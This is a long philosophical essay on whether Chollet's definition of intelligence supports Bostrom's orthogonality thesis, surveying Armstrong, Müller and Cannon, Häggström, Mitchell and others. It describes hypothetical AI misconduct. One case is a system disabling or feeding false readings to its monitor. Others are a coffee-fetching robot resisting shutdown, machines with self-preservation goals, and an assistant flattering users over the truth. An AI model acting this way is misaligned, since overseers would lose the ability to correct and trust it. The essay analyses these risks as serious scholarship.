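Armstrong starts with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. AIXI pursues whatever reward signal it is given, but no computer could run it. Armstrong then imagines an agent with AIXI's powers and some goal G, tasked with designing a machine that could exist in the real world and would accomplish G. If the designer would succeed, such a machine is possible, even though the designer could not be built.

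This thought experiment proves less than it seems to. If efficient real machines could have only certain final goals, and G were not among them, even an ideal designer would either fail to build a machine for G or build one with a different goal that happened to be useful for G. Armstrong lists seven things that a person who denies orthogonality has to accept, including that a human society with huge resources and a million years to try could not build an efficient agent with goal G. That sounds implausible, but, as Armstrong says, the later items on the list all derive from the initial claim that no such agent can exist. They show how bold that claim is, but they aren't independent evidence against it.

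The part of his paper closest to the argument about Chollet concerns an Oracle, a superintelligent machine that answers questions accurately. It has five steps:

1. Suppose that people could build an Oracle that correctly predicts the consequences of actions.
2. Take an AI of roughly human ability that has a final goal G. Armstrong argues separately that if people can build such AIs at all, there is very little limit on what G could be.
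3. The AI asks the Oracle what would happen if it took each of various actions.
4. The AI takes the action that best accomplishes G.
5. The AI and the Oracle together make up a superintelligent agent with goal G.

Anyone who thinks a superintelligence could not have goal G must therefore think nobody could build an Oracle. Armstrong finds this very hard to accept, since every superintelligence has to predict the results of its own actions, and the skeptic would have to say that a superintelligence loses this skill as soon as its goal changes.

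The weakest step is asking the Oracle about each action. This would work very well in chess, because a player rarely has more than a few dozen legal moves to ask about. But in business or war, the best plan may be one that an AI of human ability would never think of. The AI could ask the Oracle to suggest plans, but then the Oracle has to search for ways to achieve a goal that somebody else supplies. Armstrong's summary mentions general-purpose planners alongside Oracles, so he probably had this in mind.

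The construction also assumes that the Oracle answers honestly. A superintelligence with aims of its own might slant its answers, and someone who believes that every superintelligence must have such aims will not accept that an honest Oracle is possible. Armstrong has shifted the disagreement from whether a superintelligence could want G to whether anyone could obtain its abilities on request.

A high score on Chollet's measure across a broad scope is evidence that a system can learn to do the tasks it is given. One can therefore adapt Armstrong's construction by replacing the Oracle with a learner that is intelligent in Chollet's sense. A simple controller holds a scoring function for some goal, such as increasing the number of paperclips in a warehouse. It gives the learner that function as a task, runs the resulting skill program, and repeats the process when circumstances change. The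 controller does not need much intelligence, and the combined system would keep making paperclips with all the learner's skill.

Armstrong comes close to this version in another passage. He points out that a person with a gun to their head will work hard at almost any task the gunman sets. Their final goal is to stay alive, their instrumental goals are whatever the gunman wants, and their intelligence is unchanged. He then describes a single AI that contains both gunman and captive. A simple monitor, which in Chollet's terms is a scoring function, measures progress toward G and punishes or erases the rest of the system if there is too little.

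It is debatable whether such a combination has G as its final goal. By Armstrong's informal test, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points, so a machine that ends up making ice cream in any circumstances has ice cream among its goals. The combination would pass this test while the monitor worked. But the reasoning part has survival as its goal, and if it found a way to disable the monitor or feed it false readings, it would have no reason to keep pursuing G. Armstrong suggests that a humanlike system would eventually adopt the imposed goal as its own, as hostages sometimes side with their captors. That may be true of people, but he gives no reason to expect it of machines in general.

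Goals about the distant future are also a difficulty for the version with Chollet's learner. A learner improves through feedback, and a warehouse count provides it every day. The goal of filling the galaxy with paperclips a million years from now provides none in time to be useful. To pursue it, the agent would have to predict and plan, which is what Bostrom means by intelligence. Müller and Cannon likewise hold that the orthogonality thesis requires a notion of "instrumental intelligence". A fast learner might well become a good planner, since planning is a skill too, but Chollet's definition does not guarantee it.

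Armstrong does not think he has proved the thesis for machines that people could build. For those, he defends only the claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on final goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes his paper as ambiguous between a claim about what is possible and something stronger. The phrase about constraint does suggest the stronger claim. But Armstrong also says that the thesis matters to AI designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence will not guarantee good goals. The claim about possibility is enough to support that warning.

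### One learner with many tasks, or many agents with different goals

ARC-style tests can provide evidence that a single system can do well at many different tasks. Bostrom's thesis is about the range of possible systems, and holds that for almost any final goal, some intelligent system could have it. One system's versatility alone does not establish this.

In a world where people could learn a foreign language only out of a desire for money, any translator could handle love letters, tax law or recipes. An examiner could change the text at will and still get excellent work, yet all the translators would have the same final goal. Conversely, one machine might be superb at counting sand and another at calculating pi, with no way to get either to pursue anything else. Final goals would then vary widely, but no single machine would be versatile.

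AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI that a computer could in principle run, has something in common with the translators. It can pursue any reward signal, so its scoring function can be freely replaced. But Yudkowsky points out that its design limits its goals to what reaches it through its senses. It would not be easy to give it a goal about whether there are large diamonds somewhere in the world. Someone who watched it master many tasks might think it could have any final goal, even though all its goals are about its sensory input.

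The argument from Chollet's measure to Bostrom's thesis must therefore also assume that a designer could permanently give the learner a final goal without reducing its ability. If so, the designer could make many different agents by copying one versatile learner and giving each copy a different goal. Without this assumption, the learner's success at many tasks may depend on goals it already had. Bostrom notes that for an agent really to have a set of motives, they may need to be integrated with its decision-making, which takes processing power.

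### Whether joining a goal to a learner costs ability

The general reason to expect no loss is that facts are the same for everyone. How many paperclips a factory will produce under a given plan is a factual question, and a person who hates paperclips can answer it as well as one who loves them. An agent that could answer enough such questions would need only a rule for choosing between the answers.

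Some AI designs have this structure. *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023), a blog post on how AI systems combine goals and knowledge, describes systems that plan with three separate parts. A world model predicts the outcome of each action, a reward function ranks the outcomes, and a planner uses both to find the best course of action. Designers can replace any one part without changing the others.

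Research on zero-shot reinforcement learning shows in more detail how such a separation can work. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent practices with one reward function and learns to collect as much reward as it can. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) surveys and organizes work on the zero-shot version, in which the agent learns about its world without knowing what it will later have to do. Someone then gives it a reward function, and it must act well without further training or planning.

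One of the oldest tools for this is the successor representation. For each way of behaving, the agent learns how often it can expect to be in each place, with later visits counting for less. Take a robot that can follow either of two routines in a building. The numbers are invented:

| Expected visits, with later ones counting less | Kitchen | Laboratory | Storeroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine A | 6 | 3 | 1 |
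| Routine B | 1 | 2 | 7 |

To find the value of a routine, the robot multiplies the visits to each room by the reward for being there and adds up the results:

V = Σ M(s) · r(s)

Here M(s) is the expected number of visits to room s, and r(s) is the reward. If the reward is 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the other rooms, routine A has a value of 6 and routine B has a value of 1, so the robot chooses A. If its owner reverses the goal by changing the kitchen's reward to −1, the values become −6 and −1, and the robot chooses B. The table stays the same, so the robot uses the same knowledge to seek out the kitchen as to avoid it.

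In larger worlds the separation lowers performance. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which Touati and colleagues trained agents of this type on recordings of exploration in simulated control tasks. Each agent then had to work out a new task from a small number of situations and their rewards. The paper reports that the agents did about 80 percent as well on these new tasks as leading methods that had trained fully on each one.

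*Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) explains one source of such losses. With unlimited computing power, a designer could work out the best behavior for every possible reward function in advance. A real agent has to summarize each reward function in a limited set of numbers, so it treats some different goals as the same. If a robot's summary did not distinguish a goal involving the laboratory from one involving the storeroom, the robot would follow the same routine for both, however well it knew the building.

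*Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes orthogonality at runtime, where a single machine can switch between arbitrary goals while it operates, from orthogonality in design, where people can build a machine for any goal. The missing 20 percent comes from requiring orthogonality at runtime. A designer who cared about only one goal could avoid the loss by training an agent on that goal from the start. The evidence would count against Bostrom's thesis only if it showed that agents with certain goals did badly however people built them, and these experiments don't show that.

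The experiments are also weaker evidence about intelligence in Chollet's sense than about knowledge. A zero-shot agent explores the world it will act in before it receives its reward function, and Chollet's formula would count what it learned there as priors. Its success is evidence that an agent can keep knowledge of a world separate from a goal. Chollet's definition is about the ability to learn efficiently in unfamiliar worlds, and it is still an open question whether that ability can also be kept separate from a goal.

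There are reasons to doubt the premise about joining. Many reinforcement learning systems have no separate world model. They directly learn how good each situation is, or what to do in it, for one particular reward, so they have to relearn a good deal when the reward changes. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues more broadly against the separation, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. It accepts that independence between intelligence and values is convenient for mathematical models, but calls it highly unrealistic in biology, psychology and practice. If machines resemble organisms in this respect, a new goal could change which things a machine learns well. The effect might be modest, because an agent that understood its own interests would have reason to learn about anything useful to its goal, but the premise does not allow for even a modest loss.

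The goal also has to last. Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent agent would normally protect its final goal, much as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he would foresee the murders. But he also reports that the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought there was a significant chance that only some goals could stay stable in powerful systems that reflect on themselves, though Christiano did not consider this the most likely outcome. Goals friendly to humans might be among the unstable ones. In that case the orthogonality thesis would be false for lasting combinations of intelligence and goals, and AI would be more dangerous than the thesis implies.

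## The case that the measure is silent on orthogonality or counts against it

Bostrom's thesis follows from Chollet's formula only if we assume that a designer can give a good learner almost any final goal without greatly reducing its ability. The formula does not include this assumption, so a critic could say that the measure has no bearing on the thesis, or even that Chollet's wider views about intelligence count against it.

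### What a measurement can leave out

Chollet left out why a system pursues its tasks because he wanted a measure that researchers could use. He was not trying to establish which minds can exist, and his choice of what to measure cannot establish that. A measure can leave out a property that is related to what it measures. For example, a thermometer doesn't measure color because it can work without it, although a blacksmith can judge the temperature of an iron bar by its glow.

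Chollet's comparison of intelligence to physical fitness suggests what better evidence would look like. Fitness can be measured with varied tests, such as a sprint, a marathon, swimming and sit-ups, and Chollet expects that people who did well on one would tend to do well on the others. Researchers would have to test many people to learn this, because it doesn't follow from the definition of a sprint. To find out whether efficient learners tend to share certain final goals, they would need a separate way of identifying goals and a large, varied collection of machines. Even then, a correlation might only reflect how people had built those machines. If every efficient learner came from a few companies that trained it to be helpful, high scores and helpfulness would go together, but an efficient learner with other goals might still be possible.

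The measure also gives no information about which goals are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* complains that writers move from what is possible to what is likely without justification. It finds Bostrom's arguments a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks that AI is bound to behave morally. Bostrom points out, for example, that an artificial mind need not care about its reputation or feel loyalty to a group, as members of a social species do. But the essay objects that readers come away with an exaggerated idea of how probable hostile AI is. Chollet's formula cannot show whether their estimate is too high or too low, because it includes nothing about what developers want or how often training goes wrong.

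A defender of the argument can reply that Bostrom's thesis is only about what is possible in principle. If learning efficiently and wanting paperclips are separate concepts, an efficient learner that wants paperclips involves no contradiction, and on one understanding of possibility that is enough to make it possible. Chollet's definition would then give the thesis some support, because it is a detailed account of intelligence, written for another purpose, that does not mention any final goal.

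How much this reply achieves depends on the kind of possibility at issue. Philosophers of science sometimes compare a solid ball of gold a mile wide with a ball of enriched uranium of the same size. Neither description contradicts itself, but someone with enough gold could make the first, while the uranium would explode long before anyone finished the second. An efficient learner that wanted paperclips might be like either ball, and the concepts alone do not settle which. AI developers need to know whether a real training run could produce such a machine. The conceptual independence of intelligence and aims is a good answer only to people who think that intelligence includes good aims by definition, who would then have to explain what Chollet's definition gets wrong.

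### Intelligence for some tasks and not for others

Bostrom's picture has a single axis for intelligence. Chollet thinks intelligence exists only relative to a scope of tasks, which people choose according to what matters to them. He says people would have no interest in a system whose scope did not overlap with their own, and would not recognize it as intelligent. He thinks they already overlook complicated and adaptable behavior that they can't relate to, such as an octopus's camouflage. This suggests an objection to the orthogonality thesis. If a system is intelligent only at some tasks, it cannot use its intelligence to pursue just any goal.

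Humans have limits of this kind. According to Chollet, they struggle to plan more than a few years ahead or to multiply ten-digit numbers. They are very good at packing shapes in two dimensions, much worse in three, and effectively unable to do it in four. His example of short and long routes fits the objection best, because only the goal changes.

The task comes from the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route that visits every point on a map and returns to the start. In *Human performance on the traveling salesman problem*, MacGregor and Ormerod (1996) used maps with 10 points and then maps with 20. Ten points allow 181,440 different tours, and twenty allow about 61 quadrillion, so nobody can solve the larger problem by checking every tour. MacGregor and Ormerod tested whether the difficulty depends on the number of points inside the map's outer boundary rather than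 the total number. If one stretches a rubber band around all the points, the shortest tour visits the points touching the band in their order along it, so a solver only has to decide where to fit in the points inside. Chollet cites this work as evidence of people's skill at finding short routes.

For four points at the corners of a square with sides one unit long, the shortest tour follows the sides and has a length of 4. The longest follows both diagonals and two of the sides, for a length of about 4.83. A simple method called furthest-neighbor finds this longest tour by always moving to the most distant point not yet visited. The same method outperformed people in the long-tour experiments by Chronicle and colleagues.

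This is probably because people see short routes more than they work them out. Baradaran, VanDrunen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling perceptual and analytical processes*, describe people as grouping the points into clusters, and clusters into larger clusters, then refining the tour from its overall shape down to the details. It is less clear how much they plan ahead. Clustering helps with short tours because it makes sense to finish one group before going on to the next, but it helps little with long tours, which gain length by jumping back and forth between distant groups.

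These experiments do not refute Bostrom, because they changed people's task but not their final goals. The participants presumably wanted much the same things, such as to help the experimenter and go home, whichever tour they had to find. People with the same final goal can also need opposite routes. For example, a courier and a taxi driver who charges by the mile may both care most about their families, but the courier may want a short route and the taxi driver a long one.

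The experiments do suggest that some goals are harder for a given kind of mind to pursue. A person who loved long tours for their own sake would begin at a disadvantage, but could still learn the furthest-neighbor method or use a computer. In a footnote, Chollet accepts that people become more general by working together or using outside resources, though he calls the gain incremental. Such help might not be enough for some goals, but Bostrom's "more or less" allows for exceptions.

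If Chollet is right about scope, the thesis does need more careful wording. It should say that, for a chosen set of tasks and a fixed level of intelligence over that set, more or less any final goal could go with that level. Nothing in the route-finding evidence shows that it couldn't. It would be unfair to test the thesis by changing the tasks along with the goal, for example by judging an agent that wants long tours only on its skill at long tours. The thesis would then look false because the level of intelligence would depend partly on the goal by definition.

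Measuring intelligence by human interests does not make a machine with strange goals any safer. To make as many paperclips as possible, a machine would have to learn about metals, money and people, and these are subjects of tasks that people care about. Chollet also does not deny that very different kinds of intelligence could exist, and he sees no reason in principle why human efficiency should be the upper limit. A machine with abilities so alien that nobody called it intelligent would be just as good at whatever it did.

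### Whether intelligence includes judgment about goals

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think a superintelligent machine should be able to question its goal and give it up, as someone who grew up wanting only to count grains of sand might. They argue that the usual case for AI risk depends on using "intelligence" in two senses. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and its second is the orthogonality thesis. They think both are true under the right interpretation. But the premise about control needs general intelligence, the human kind and more of it, while the orthogonality thesis needs instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

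Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. If it means general intelligence, they find orthogonality hard to believe, since people can reflect on and revise their goals, and a superintelligence would exceed people in nearly every domain. If it means instrumental intelligence, they doubt that the system would be dangerous. An ordinary chess program is very good at finding moves but has no information about the world beyond the board. To be a threat, it would have to take into account, for instance, that it could not win if someone turned it off. Müller and Cannon call this widening the frame and regard it as a feature of general intelligence.

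Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. People who worry about AI expect such a program to realize that it could win by bribing its opponent, or that killing everyone would improve its chances. They do not expect it to realize that winning by good play is more honorable than bribery, or that some things are more important than Go. Müller and Cannon ask why the program would have the first kind of insight but not the ethical kind, and they think the distinction is arbitrary.

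The line is less arbitrary than they suggest. Being turned off affects how many games the program wins, whereas honor does not, unless opponents refuse to play with cheats. A program whose only goal was to win would therefore have a reason to take being turned off into account and ignore honor. Another of their examples supports this. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to follow his orders, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. The general does this only for the sake of victory, and in their example she does not ask whether her side should be fighting at all.

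Müller and Cannon do not discuss Chollet, but his measure falls mostly on the instrumental side of their distinction. The evaluator provides the scoring function, and a system gets no credit for concluding that the function is bad. Yet Chollet also wants to measure how well a system handles situations its developers did not foresee, which has something in common with widening the frame. An evaluator could make moral reasoning one of the tasks by rewarding good answers to questions about which goals are worth having. A system that learned to do this from a few examples would score well and would be able to reason about goals, but it might still keep the goals it already had.

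The mathematician Häggström (2021) makes that possibility central to his direct reply, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He argues that the case for AI risk needs only instrumental intelligence. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, although he is unsure how often it would. But it would need a standard to judge whether another goal was better, and the standard it already has is its current goal. A paperclip maximizer considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would usually refuse to switch because switching would mean fewer paperclips, much as Gandhi would refuse the pill in Yudkowsky's example.

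Häggström imagines one exception, in which a more powerful machine captures the paperclip maximizer and can read its final goal. The machine promises to create and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximizer adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and threatens to destroy the maximizer and any paperclips it finds if it doesn't. The maximizer might then give up its goal because doing so would produce more paperclips.

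The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent machine could not see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if the machine switched goals for that reason, its final goal had never really been to make paperclips, but something like making paperclips until it found a worthier aim. This answer is consistent, but it makes the stability of final goals partly a matter of definition. It does not show that people could build a machine with a stable final goal.

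Müller and Cannon point out that people change their goals. But they also say that people often reflect on a goal because it conflicts with another, and a person who leaves a demanding job to spend time with their children may have cared about the children all along. Häggström suggests that people try out different aims because they lack a clear view of what they want, so his argument works best for a machine with a single, well-defined final goal. A machine whose training gave it conflicting aims might revise them much as people do, with results that would be hard to predict.

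Another of Häggström's arguments is weaker. He says that for a program whose only goal is to win at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. The claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, would then be false, and a very intelligent program would not believe it. But people who say that killing everyone would be bad don't mean that it would reduce wins at Go. If "bad" always referred to the speaker's own goal, a person and the program could not disagree about murder. Häggström's case is stronger when he gives the claim a meaning that does not depend on the program. The program could accept that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments, or would reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering, and do it anyway because its only goal was to win at Go.

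Häggström concedes that this reply would fail if three contested philosophical claims were all true: that there is an objectively correct morality, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it, and that any such agent that knows it will act on it. He calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. If it holds, a sufficiently intelligent paperclip maximizer would abandon its goal unless maximizing paperclips were morally right. He admits that his answer to Lindenfors is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a stable final goal of that kind is possible.

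Even the Tall Order might not protect people. Bostrom has considered the possibility that morality requires maximizing pleasure, in which case a superintelligence might turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produced pleasure most efficiently, which would not be human brains. Müller and Cannon accept that morality might favor human extinction, but say it would then make little sense to call extinction a risk.

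Müller and Cannon also consider a defense of orthogonality that denies any goal can be better than another. They object that people who warn about AI have neither stated nor justified this assumption, and that it would leave them unable to discuss whether extinction is bad. Häggström considers this a straw man, since he is very skeptical of moral realism himself but argues about ethics almost every day. His main reply does not require relativism, because it allows the machine's goal to be objectively terrible, so long as knowing this would not compel the machine to change it.

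Using a suggestion from Armstrong, Häggström describes a range of positions between orthogonality and the Tall Order. A machine's final goal might change as it reflected, until it reached one that it kept. If orthogonality is true, the machine could settle on almost any goal, whereas under the Tall Order it could settle only on the morally correct one. Christiano raised a possibility in between, that only some goals could stay stable. Developers would then have less freedom than Bostrom's thesis implies, and would need to start the machine close enough to a good stable goal. Chollet's formula cannot help them find such a goal, because it scores how a system learns the tasks it is given and does not track the system's own goals over time.

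Häggström thinks that uncertainty about the Tall Order lowers the risk from AI without removing it. In 2021 he put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at very roughly 10 percent. Müller and Cannon reject the argument for existential catastrophe, but they accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do significant, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly. For a developer deciding which safeguards to build, the two sides differ less than their conclusions suggest.

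### Minds with something at stake

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects to separating intelligence from goals. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she argues that human intelligence is a closely integrated system in which emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense shape how people think. She sees nothing in psychology or neuroscience to suggest that pure rationality could be separated from this system and combined with any goal. If she is right, Chollet's measure captures one aspect of the system, and the fact that it omits the others does not show that intelligence can exist without them.

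Mitchell's evidence concerns how human minds work. It is a good reason to distrust the assumption that a machine would be like a person without emotions. It is weaker evidence about machines that work in some other way, and language models have since learned to do a great deal without a human body or childhood. Mitchell has also argued that a superintelligent machine would know what people wanted. It probably would, but an agent can know what someone wants without caring about it, as swindlers do.

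*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, which also rejects the separation of intelligence from values, dismisses the paperclip scenario for assuming that the separation is absolute. But the scenario requires only one machine that combines great ability with a harmful goal. Evolution has produced minds with very different values, not all of them kind. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes its host's eggs out of the nest, an adaptation that serves the cuckoo and harms the host. Even if intelligence always comes with values, someone still has to show that people could live with those values.

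The enactive approach to the mind differs in requiring that an intelligent agent have goals of its own. Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke applied it to AI in *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2009). In this view, things matter to a living being because it must constantly keep itself alive. Sugar is food for a bacterium because the bacterium will die without nourishment. A robot that seeks out light may behave similarly, but nothing is at stake for it, and the goal belongs to whoever designed it. Froese and Ziemke hold that to have goals of its own, an artificial agent would need to produce and maintain its own identity and regulate its interactions with its surroundings to remain viable. A system could score very high on Chollet's measure without doing either.

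If Froese and Ziemke are right, the orthogonality thesis hardly applies to today's machines, which have no final goals in the full sense. It would also need an exception for future machines that did have them. On their account, such a machine must be concerned with its own continued existence, so it could not value survival only as a means of making paperclips. This would limit which final goals can go with intelligence, but not in a reassuring way, because a machine that valued survival for its own sake might resist being turned off even when staying on did nothing for its other goals.

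Defenders of the risk argument also don't need goals in the enactive sense. Häggström treats an AI's goal as whatever it acts to achieve, and says that AI theory has taken this functional approach since Turing. A chess program has nothing at stake in a game, but it still finds winning moves and beats people. If a more capable system pursued some outcome in the world as reliably, it would be a problem for people in its way whether or not the outcome mattered to it. This argument assumes that the system is pursuing something, whether developers gave it an aim or it acquired one in training, but a learner can score high on Chollet's measure without pursuing anything beyond its current task.

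## Chollet's view that intelligence without goals is not dangerous

Chollet thinks a system that learns well and pursues nothing beyond its current task is harmless. The summary accompanying *Pattern Recognition vs True Intelligence* (2024), his interview on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST), describes his view of intelligence as a tool for turning information into useful models. According to the summary, he thinks intelligence isn't dangerous in itself and that what matters is how people choose to use it, and he doesn't share the apocalyptic fears of some AI researchers.

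### Intelligence as a tool

A model here is an account of how something works that is good enough to act on. Someone who works out the rules of an unfamiliar card game by watching a few hands has a model of the game. Chollet thinks that intelligence produces the model, and that what anyone then does with it is a separate matter.

In June 2024, Chollet gave a more vivid comparison in *Francois Chollet*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A strategy-game player can see part of the map, remembers how other parts used to look, and knows nothing about the rest. A pathfinding algorithm finds a route to wherever the player wants to go. Chollet asked Patel to replace the map with all the situations a person might meet in the future. Intelligence finds a route through them "once you set a goal", as far as the available information allows. If the map were complete and never changed, one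 could store every route in advance and would need no intelligence. A pathfinding algorithm has no destination of its own, so the comparison separates intelligence from goals about as sharply as Bostrom does.

In a September 2019 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Chollet came closest to saying why a machine would not acquire motives by itself. He said that humanlike intelligence would require emotions and consciousness, but that intelligent systems in general would not. His example was science, which he regards as a problem-solving system that is more capable than any individual but has no feelings. Animals evolved emotions to guide their behavior. A machine developed for other purposes may never need them, and he was confident that they would not appear unless its designers put them in. He was talking about feelings, but similar reasoning might apply to goals, since a machine that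 only builds models has no behavior to guide.

On this view, an intelligent machine would be dangerous only if somebody also gave it a goal and the autonomy to act on that goal without a person approving each step.

Chollet told Fridman that very advanced agents could be entirely unlike humans. He suggested picturing a mind as an arrow, whose length is its intelligence and whose direction is how humanlike it is. His view that intelligence without goals is not dangerous does not depend on intelligent machines resembling people.

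Some of Chollet's views have changed. In 2019 he said that intelligence could never be truly general, and that he was never quite sure what people meant by artificial general intelligence, or AGI. His website now lists general intelligence among his research interests. In March 2026 he presented his own approach to AGI in *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI*, an episode of Lightcone, a podcast from the startup investor Y Combinator. He may still think that generality has limits, but he is now trying to build the kind of system whose safety is in dispute. He also seems to have become more confident in his views about risk. In 2019 he declined to make long-term predictions because he thought nobody could foresee the dangers of AI in 50 or 100 years. The 2024 summary is firmer, although summaries tend to leave out qualifications.

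Chollet told Fridman that so many people expect a catastrophe because a superintelligence that destroys civilization makes a good story and resembles religious myths in which the world ends and a new order begins. He may be right about the appeal, but that doesn't make the prediction false, just as the great floods in many mythologies don't show that floods never happen.

### What Chollet does fear

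In *What worries me about AI*, published in March 2018, Chollet described how much companies could learn about people from their online activity. An algorithm with access to someone's Facebook "likes" could judge their personality better than their friends could. With enough data, a company could predict a few days ahead that a person would start a new relationship, and with whom, or identify people at risk of suicide. Chollet worked at Google at the time, and a blog post from that May, *Algorithms at your service, not you at theirs*, compared his essay to an "Oppenheimer moment".

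He worried about combining such predictions with control over what people see. He told Fridman the following year that an algorithm can estimate a user's state of mind, predict how the user will react to different items, show the one most likely to move the user in a chosen direction, and repeat. To strengthen one of your political beliefs, for example, a platform could show your posts about it to people who agree, and their approval would encourage you. To weaken the belief, it could show the posts to opponents, who would attack you, and you might think twice next time. A platform could do this to a whole population at once, on behalf of a government or for its own profit.

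Chollet found it especially worrying that manipulation can happen without anyone intending it. The algorithms he discussed maximize engagement, such as clicks, which he said seems innocuous at first. But fake news often attracts more clicks than real news, because its writers can make it as surprising as they like.

An example with invented numbers shows how an algorithm might go further and change the reader. A news feed shows a reader one item on each of ten visits. When calm, the reader clicks on a fifth of the items, for an average of 2 clicks over the ten visits. When angry, the reader clicks on two fifths. One article never gets a click, but its headline makes the reader angry for the remaining visits. If the feed begins with that article, it gets no click on the first visit but an average of 9 × 0.4 = 3.6 clicks from the other nine. An algorithm that maximizes total clicks will therefore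 begin by making the reader angry, even if its programmers never thought about anger.

Chollet's remedy is to let users choose the objective. A YouTube user, for example, could ask to learn about a subject as quickly as possible, with accuracy taken into account. He thinks rating individual items, as on Spotify, is not enough, because the company still decides what the ratings are for. He would also be uncomfortable with companies steering people's opinions, even toward good ends. He considered the remedy unrealistic in 2019, but still lists steerable recommendation engines among his interests.

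Fridman objected that even a setting for "learning" depends on somebody's decision about what counts as learning. He had learned a lot from a documentary about the flat-earth theory, which other viewers might find worthless. Chollet replied that this was mostly a problem of interface design, and that people who felt manipulated should be able to switch to another algorithm. But people who are being manipulated may not feel manipulated, and Chollet himself said that very few people notice anything wrong with their feeds.

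### One premise, two conclusions

Chollet and those who fear an AI catastrophe agree that intelligence does not determine a system's goals. Chollet concludes that intelligence alone is harmless, because it has no goals. The others conclude that a very capable system could have harmful goals. Both conclusions can be true, because Chollet's is about intelligence by itself and theirs is about a system that also has goals.

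In October 2025, Fortune quoted deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio warning about machines that are much smarter than people and have "preservation goals" of their own. Chollet could accept this warning, since it is about intelligence combined with a goal. He and Bengio disagree about how easily that combination would arise.

Chollet expects people to supply the goals, so he worries about who controls the algorithms. Others agree that people will supply the goals but still see a danger. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, argues on Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?* that as AI becomes more powerful, even a system that reliably follows instructions will become dangerous, because of what some users will want. This is a problem for Chollet's remedy of giving everyone control. That remedy suits news feeds, where a person's settings mainly affect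 that person, but a tool that can work out how to achieve any goal might help one user ruin the lives of many others.

It is also not hard to turn such a tool into an agent. A short program can repeatedly prompt it for the next step, like the simple controller in the adapted version of Armstrong's construction. Companies have good commercial reasons to build such agents, because customers would often rather have a job done than be told how to do it. Chollet is right that somebody has to add the goal and the autonomy, but many people want to add them. His view is still useful in practice, because if the danger arises when a company gives a system goals and access to the world, regulators can focus on that decision and leave research on efficient learning alone.

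The comparison with a tool also holds only if the user can keep control of it. The physicist Anthony Aguirre said on the podcast Clearer Thinking in July 2025 that people could not control a true superintelligence, any more than a fern could control General Motors, because the gap in speed and complexity would be too large. If he is right, choosing the goal would not be enough to keep control. A person who asks for a route across a city can check the map and reject a road they dislike, but they would have little idea what a plan with a million steps involves, even if they chose its goal.

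A request can also leave out things that matter. On another episode of Clearer Thinking, Connor Leahy, who leads the AI safety company Conjecture, imagined an owner telling a highly intelligent robot to fetch coffee as fast as possible. The robot breaks through a wall and runs over the owner's cats. When the owner reaches for the off button, the robot stops them because it couldn't fetch the coffee if it were switched off, not because it has any will to live.

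The robot damages the wall and hurts the cats because the owner's instruction did not mention them. The struggle over the button is a case of Bostrom's instrumental convergence. Neither problem requires the robot to have a final goal of its own, since the owner supplied its only goal. But Leahy's example depends heavily on the words "as fast as possible" and on a robot that gives them priority over everything else. A robot trained to stop when told would have less reason to resist. Tarsney's question of how many goals favor seeking power also remains open.

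Chollet already accepts the problem of incomplete instructions, because maximizing engagement is an example of it. He told Fridman that as computers took over the rest of machine learning, people would concentrate on choosing what a system should optimize, and that "loss function engineer" would probably become a job title. The main difference between his example and Leahy's is that Leahy's robot tries to stop people from changing its objective once they notice the mistake. A news feed does not, although the company may be reluctant to lose the revenue. Chollet's approach can work as long as people can correct the objective after seeing its effects, but more capable systems might not let them.

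A machine might also acquire goals nobody chose. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares and the political scientist Yascha Mounk discussed what happens when machines develop motivations, and why AI is harder to control than traditional software. One reason is that programmers write traditional software line by line, whereas training adjusts a neural network until its outputs score well, and nobody writes down the goals the network ends up with.

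Chollet's account of generalization helps explain how this could go wrong. If the largest object in every training grid is blue, a learner that keeps the largest object and one that keeps the blue object will do equally well in training. Training can leave a system's aims uncertain in the same way. Suppose a company trains an assistant by rewarding it whenever users are satisfied. An assistant that aims to help people and one that aims to win their approval would behave alike as long as users could judge the work, but differently once a flattering mistake pleased users more than an unwelcome truth.

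Chollet remarked in 2019 that consciousness and emotions will not appear unless designers put them in, but this may not be true of goals. Nobody programmed language models to translate, but they learned to because translating helped them predict their training text. Whether a network can acquire lasting goals in the same way is an empirical question. A company that rewards agents for finishing long tasks at least encourages them to keep working toward an outcome, which is closer to having a goal than building models is.

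### Whether skill alone can do harm

Chollet also argued in *François Chollet on Deep Learning and the Meaning of Intelligence* (2024), an episode of physicist Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape, that language models like those of 2024 would never be truly intelligent, although other kinds of AI might be. According to MLST, he thought these models had "near-zero intelligence".

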